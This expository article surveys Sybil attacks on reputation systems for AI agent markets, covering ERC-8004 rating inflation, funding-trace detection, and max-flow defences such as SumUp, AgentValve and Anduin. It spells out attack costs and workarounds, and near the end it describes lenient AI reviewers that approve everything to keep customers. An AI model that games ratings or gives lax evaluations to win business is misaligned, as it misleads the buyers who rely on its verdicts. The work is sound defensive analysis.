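*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard to help agents from different organisations find and assess one another without already knowing whom to trust. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and points to a description of its services, the Reputation Registry stores ratings, and the Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning a job.

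Anyone who pays the transaction fees can register as many agents as they like. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain markets by October 2026. Owners can also transfer an identity, along with its ratings, to someone else.

In the first draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent had to authorise a customer before the customer could rate it. A later draft kept this rule but warned that Sybil attacks were still possible, since an owner can authorise fake customers. The version that went live in January 2026 dropped the rule. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that any account can rate any agent without having used or paid it. Only the agent's owner and authorised operators are barred, and they can get around this by opening another account.

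A rating can be any number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, and the built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Restricting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would not help much. An agent with one rating of 80 needs only one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and Xiong and colleagues found that one extra rating was enough for the median agent on every blockchain they studied. The median fee for submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on the Base blockchain.

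The standard's designers expected users to count reviews only from reviewers they had reason to trust, not to use the plain average as a trust score. They expected other services to keep track of who those reviewers were, but Xiong and colleagues report that no services for tracking reviewers' reputations existed yet.

### What removing suspicious ratings did

The study covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026. To find Sybil groups, the researchers traced the first payment into each reviewer's account back to its source, including across blockchains, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. A new account needs money to pay transaction fees, so someone who opens a hundred accounts will often fund them all from the same place.

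| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median score change for agents with both kinds of rating | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

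On BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged ratings left most rated agents with no score. Agents that other reviewers had also rated kept a score, but some scores rose and others fell. On Ethereum these scores fell, so the flagged reviewers had been inflating them. The inflation was largest for agents that offered a service, which are the ones a customer is most likely to consider. Their scores fell by a median of 15.9 points.

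On BNB Smart Chain the scores rose, so the flagged ratings had been lowering them. One funder funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the blockchain's total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. A program that gives nearly every agent a 70 lowers the average of any agent that other reviewers rate higher, even if its owner didn't intend sabotage.

### How far to trust the flags

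A common funder is evidence of a connection but does not prove collusion. An exchange may send withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and a platform may pay the first fees for all its users. The study's rule excludes smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, but an exchange's ordinary account would still count. Because the method follows chains of payments, one such account could merge many unrelated reviewers into a single group. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns.

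On Base, 770 ratings cited a payment, and the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. The researchers conclude that citing a payment means little, because nobody checks the citation. But 669 of the 770 pointed to payments that took place, nearly all of them through one marketplace's escrow account. Some of the flagged reviewers may have been real customers with a common source of funds. Others may have been owners who paid their own agents to make the ratings look genuine, and funding records alone don't show which were which.

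The method also misses attackers who fund each account from a different exchange, because those accounts have no common source. Because it excludes smart contracts, it also seems to miss one of the study's clearest examples, an operator who used a contract to fund 80 accounts on Base. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never used again.

Those percentages are therefore rough, but the case against the scores does not depend on them. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents there commonly accept.

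Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and capping each funder's influence. A median alone would add little protection while agents have so few ratings. Rated agents on Base have an average of 4.3 ratings each, so five fake ratings would usually be enough to control the median, at a cost of about 1.4 cents.

### Limiting trust by the links between groups

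*Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) distinguishes two responses to fake accounts. Sybil detection tries to identify them, as the funding analysis does, while Sybil tolerance limits the harm they can do together. Tolerance relies on the fact that an attacker can easily create accounts but must persuade honest participants to trust them.

The max-flow rule, one alternative to EigenTrust, quantifies this idea by treating each act of trust as a one-way link with limited capacity. The maximum flow from one participant to another is the most that can travel along all the routes between them at once without exceeding any link's capacity.

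Suppose Alice is considering two sellers, Dan and a shop that belongs to Mallory, who also controls 1,000 fake raters.

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Alice → Bob | 5 |
| Alice → Carol | 4 |
| Bob → Dan | 3 |
| Carol → Dan | 3 |
| Carol → Mallory | 2 |
| Mallory → each of 1,000 fake raters | 1,000 |
| Each fake rater → Mallory's shop | 1,000 |

Dan receives 3 units through Bob and 3 through Carol, for a score of 6. The shop has 1,000 glowing ratings but scores only 2, because all trust that reaches the fake raters has to pass through Carol's link to Mallory. Adding more fake raters or raising the ratings among them wouldn't change the score. To raise it, Mallory needs more trust from honest participants. For example, a link of capacity 3 from Bob would raise the shop's score to 5.

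The maximum flow between two participants equals the capacity of the smallest cut, where a cut is any set of links whose removal would leave no route between them. An attacker's score therefore cannot exceed the total capacity of the links from honest participants to the attacker's accounts.

This limit applies to one seller at a time. If Alice's software pays any seller up to its score, Mallory can open 1,000 shops that each score 2 and cheat Alice out of 2 units through each shop. AgentValve, the payment system that Zhang and colleagues designed, prevents this by using up trust. Each payment reserves capacity along its route. If the buyer complains, that capacity is permanently lost. If the buyer is satisfied, it becomes available again, and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller worth the amount paid. A new seller can also buy a first link from a trusted seed for a non-refundable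 fee equal to the link's capacity.

In simulations with up to 10,000 fake accounts, the amount honest buyers could lose at any one time stayed at the capacity of the links into the attacker's group. Under a simple count of positive ratings, that amount grew in proportion to the number of fake accounts. The first result follows from the mathematics, so the simulations mainly confirm that the software implements the rule.

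### Honest participants with few connections

Researchers first developed these defences for social networks. SybilGuard, from 2006, assumes that friendships between honest users and fake accounts are rare, so random paths from friend to friend that start among honest users mostly stay among them. It traces such paths from each user, and a user accepts a stranger if their paths cross. SumUp is the max-flow voting system by Tran, Min and colleagues.

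*The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) compares how much an attacker gains from each link to an honest user. In a network of n users, the number of fake identities accepted per link grows in proportion to √n log n under SybilGuard and to log n under its successor, SybilLimit, while SumUp's limit does not grow with n. Ignoring constant factors, a network of a million users would accept about 14,000 fakes per link under SybilGuard and 14 under SybilLimit.

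In 2010, Viswanath and colleagues compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and SybilInfer. According to *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, they found that all four in effect rank users by how well connected they are to a trusted user, and that the results depend on the network's community structure. If honest users form several loosely connected communities, those far from the trusted user can look like fakes. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) describes the opposite error, in which an attacker places links to appear part of the trusted user's community.

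Early tests could easily miss such problems. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) points out that researchers had tested these four designs only on real networks with artificial groups of fakes added. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites later work in which attacks from the edge of a network defeated defences that look for a narrow connection between the honest and fake regions.

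Agent markets are still so sparse that honest participants often have too few connections for AgentValve to route their payments. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments on a network of 1,055 participants that they built from Ethereum transactions. Even with the most generous settings, AgentValve found a route for only half, and for 44 no set of routes had enough capacity. On a denser artificial network of 8,192 participants, every payment went through. A market that adopts this defence early would therefore turn away many honest sellers.

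### Anduin: trust from payment records

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies maximum flow to payments that agents have already made, so nobody has to leave a rating. The data come from x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service as part of the request for it. They cover 66 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments were worth only $6.1 million in total, and the median was one cent.

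Anduin rates a new seller separately for each buyer. It looks for other customers who have paid both the new seller and a seller that the buyer already uses. Trust flows from the buyer to the familiar seller, then through those customers to the new seller, and the capacity of each link is the amount paid.

For example, suppose a buyer has paid a familiar seller $4. One other customer has paid both the familiar seller and the new one $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each. The maximum flow is 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's $4 link. Ramji and colleagues found this version too blunt, since many sellers get the same score. A second version lets each customer use the full $4 separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. A third multiplies the $4 by the number of such customers and lets them share the result, which gives 8. The third version had the best balance of accuracy and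 resistance to attack.

An attacker can move money between its own accounts for little more than the transaction fees. To influence a buyer's ratings, however, those accounts must pay sellers the buyer already uses, and the attacker does not get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three versions, the attacker's seller cannot score higher than the total paid to those sellers, however many accounts the attacker creates. If 1,000 fake customers spend $5 between them at those sellers, the highest possible score is 5.

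### What manipulation would cost

To test the ratings, the researchers used 90 days of payments to predict which new seller each buyer would pay next. In the following 30 days, only 813 of the 136,646 buyers paid an established seller they had not used before, so the results describe a small and unusually active group. The researchers compared the ratings with collaborative filtering, the common technique behind "customers who bought this also bought" suggestions. Here, it counted how many customers two sellers shared, regardless of how much those customers had paid.

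| | Collaborative filtering | Anduin, third version |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers whose next new seller was ranked first | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| Cost of a place in the top 25 for all 813 buyers | $50 | $554 |
| Cost of first place for the buyer who spent most | $1.86 | $291 |

Anduin predicted purchases about as well as collaborative filtering, and buying first place in its ranking cost 23 times as much. Its accuracy rose to 25.5% when it counted the days on which a buyer paid a seller instead of the dollars paid. An attacker would need time as well as money to fake a record of payments on many days.

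Whether $8,259 is enough to deter an attack depends on what the attacker stands to gain. It is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days, so an attacker that diverted more than 20% of similar spending would profit. A targeted attack offers a better return. The buyer who spent the most had paid out $12,612, and first place on that buyer's list cost only 2.3% of that amount.

The costs also depend on the attacker owning none of the sellers the buyer already uses. An attacker could get around this by offering one cheap, honest service and waiting for customers. Its fake accounts could then pay that service, and the money would return to the attacker. In the first version of Anduin, the resulting score could not exceed what the buyer had paid the honest service. In the third version, this limit disappears because every extra fake customer multiplies the capacity. EigenTrust's spies earned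 trust for their accomplices in much the same way.

Even when the assumption holds, the attacker's payments to other sellers may not be a pure loss, because the attacker gets real services that it might use or resell.

All the attacks were calculations on recorded data, and nobody has reported how Anduin performs against real attackers. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Circle has a commercial interest in showing that payment records are useful, but others can check the proofs independently.

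### When the service for sale is evaluation

Anduin measures success by whether a buyer went on to pay a seller, which reveals little about the quality of the service. Repeat purchases are reasonable evidence for a weather feed or a file converter, since customers soon notice if it fails. But the buyer of an evaluation often cannot tell whether the verdict was right, and may have paid for the evaluation because they could not judge the matter themselves.

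Suppose 95% of the programs submitted to a code reviewer are sound. A reviewer that approves everything is right 95% of the time, never delays anyone and may keep nearly all its customers. A stricter reviewer that catches the faulty 5% but sometimes holds up a sound program could easily lose business to the lenient one. If the agents under review choose and pay the reviewer, they have even more reason to prefer the lenient one. Anduin would then pass trust to lenient reviewers through real customers' payments, without any fake accounts.

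Using up trust after a complaint does not solve this, because it works only if the customer discovers the mistake in time. AgentValve releases the reserved capacity if the buyer says nothing before the deadline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that buyers who fail to recognise bad service can therefore lose money repeatedly. A faulty program may run for months before anyone learns that the reviewer should have rejected it. Payments from many customers are also not always independent evidence of a reviewer's quality. If the customers all picked the reviewer from the same leaderboard, their payments are copied evidence of the kind Bara describes.

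A market for evaluators could base the links on checked outcomes instead of money. For instance, it could give each evaluator 100 disguised yes-or-no test questions and set the capacity of its link to the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. An evaluator that is right 80% of the time would get a capacity of about 60. Evaluators that guess at random would average zero, but if the market counted negative scores as zero, the lucky ones among 1,000 guessers would get a total capacity of about 4,000. Requiring at least 70 right answers would fix this, since there is only about a 4% chance that any of the 1,000 would pass.

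Since 1,000 copies of one good model would all pass, the market would also need to charge for each link, as AgentValve does with its entry fee, or limit the total capacity available to newcomers.

ERC-8004 includes a Validation Registry for independent checks, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on any of the three blockchains.
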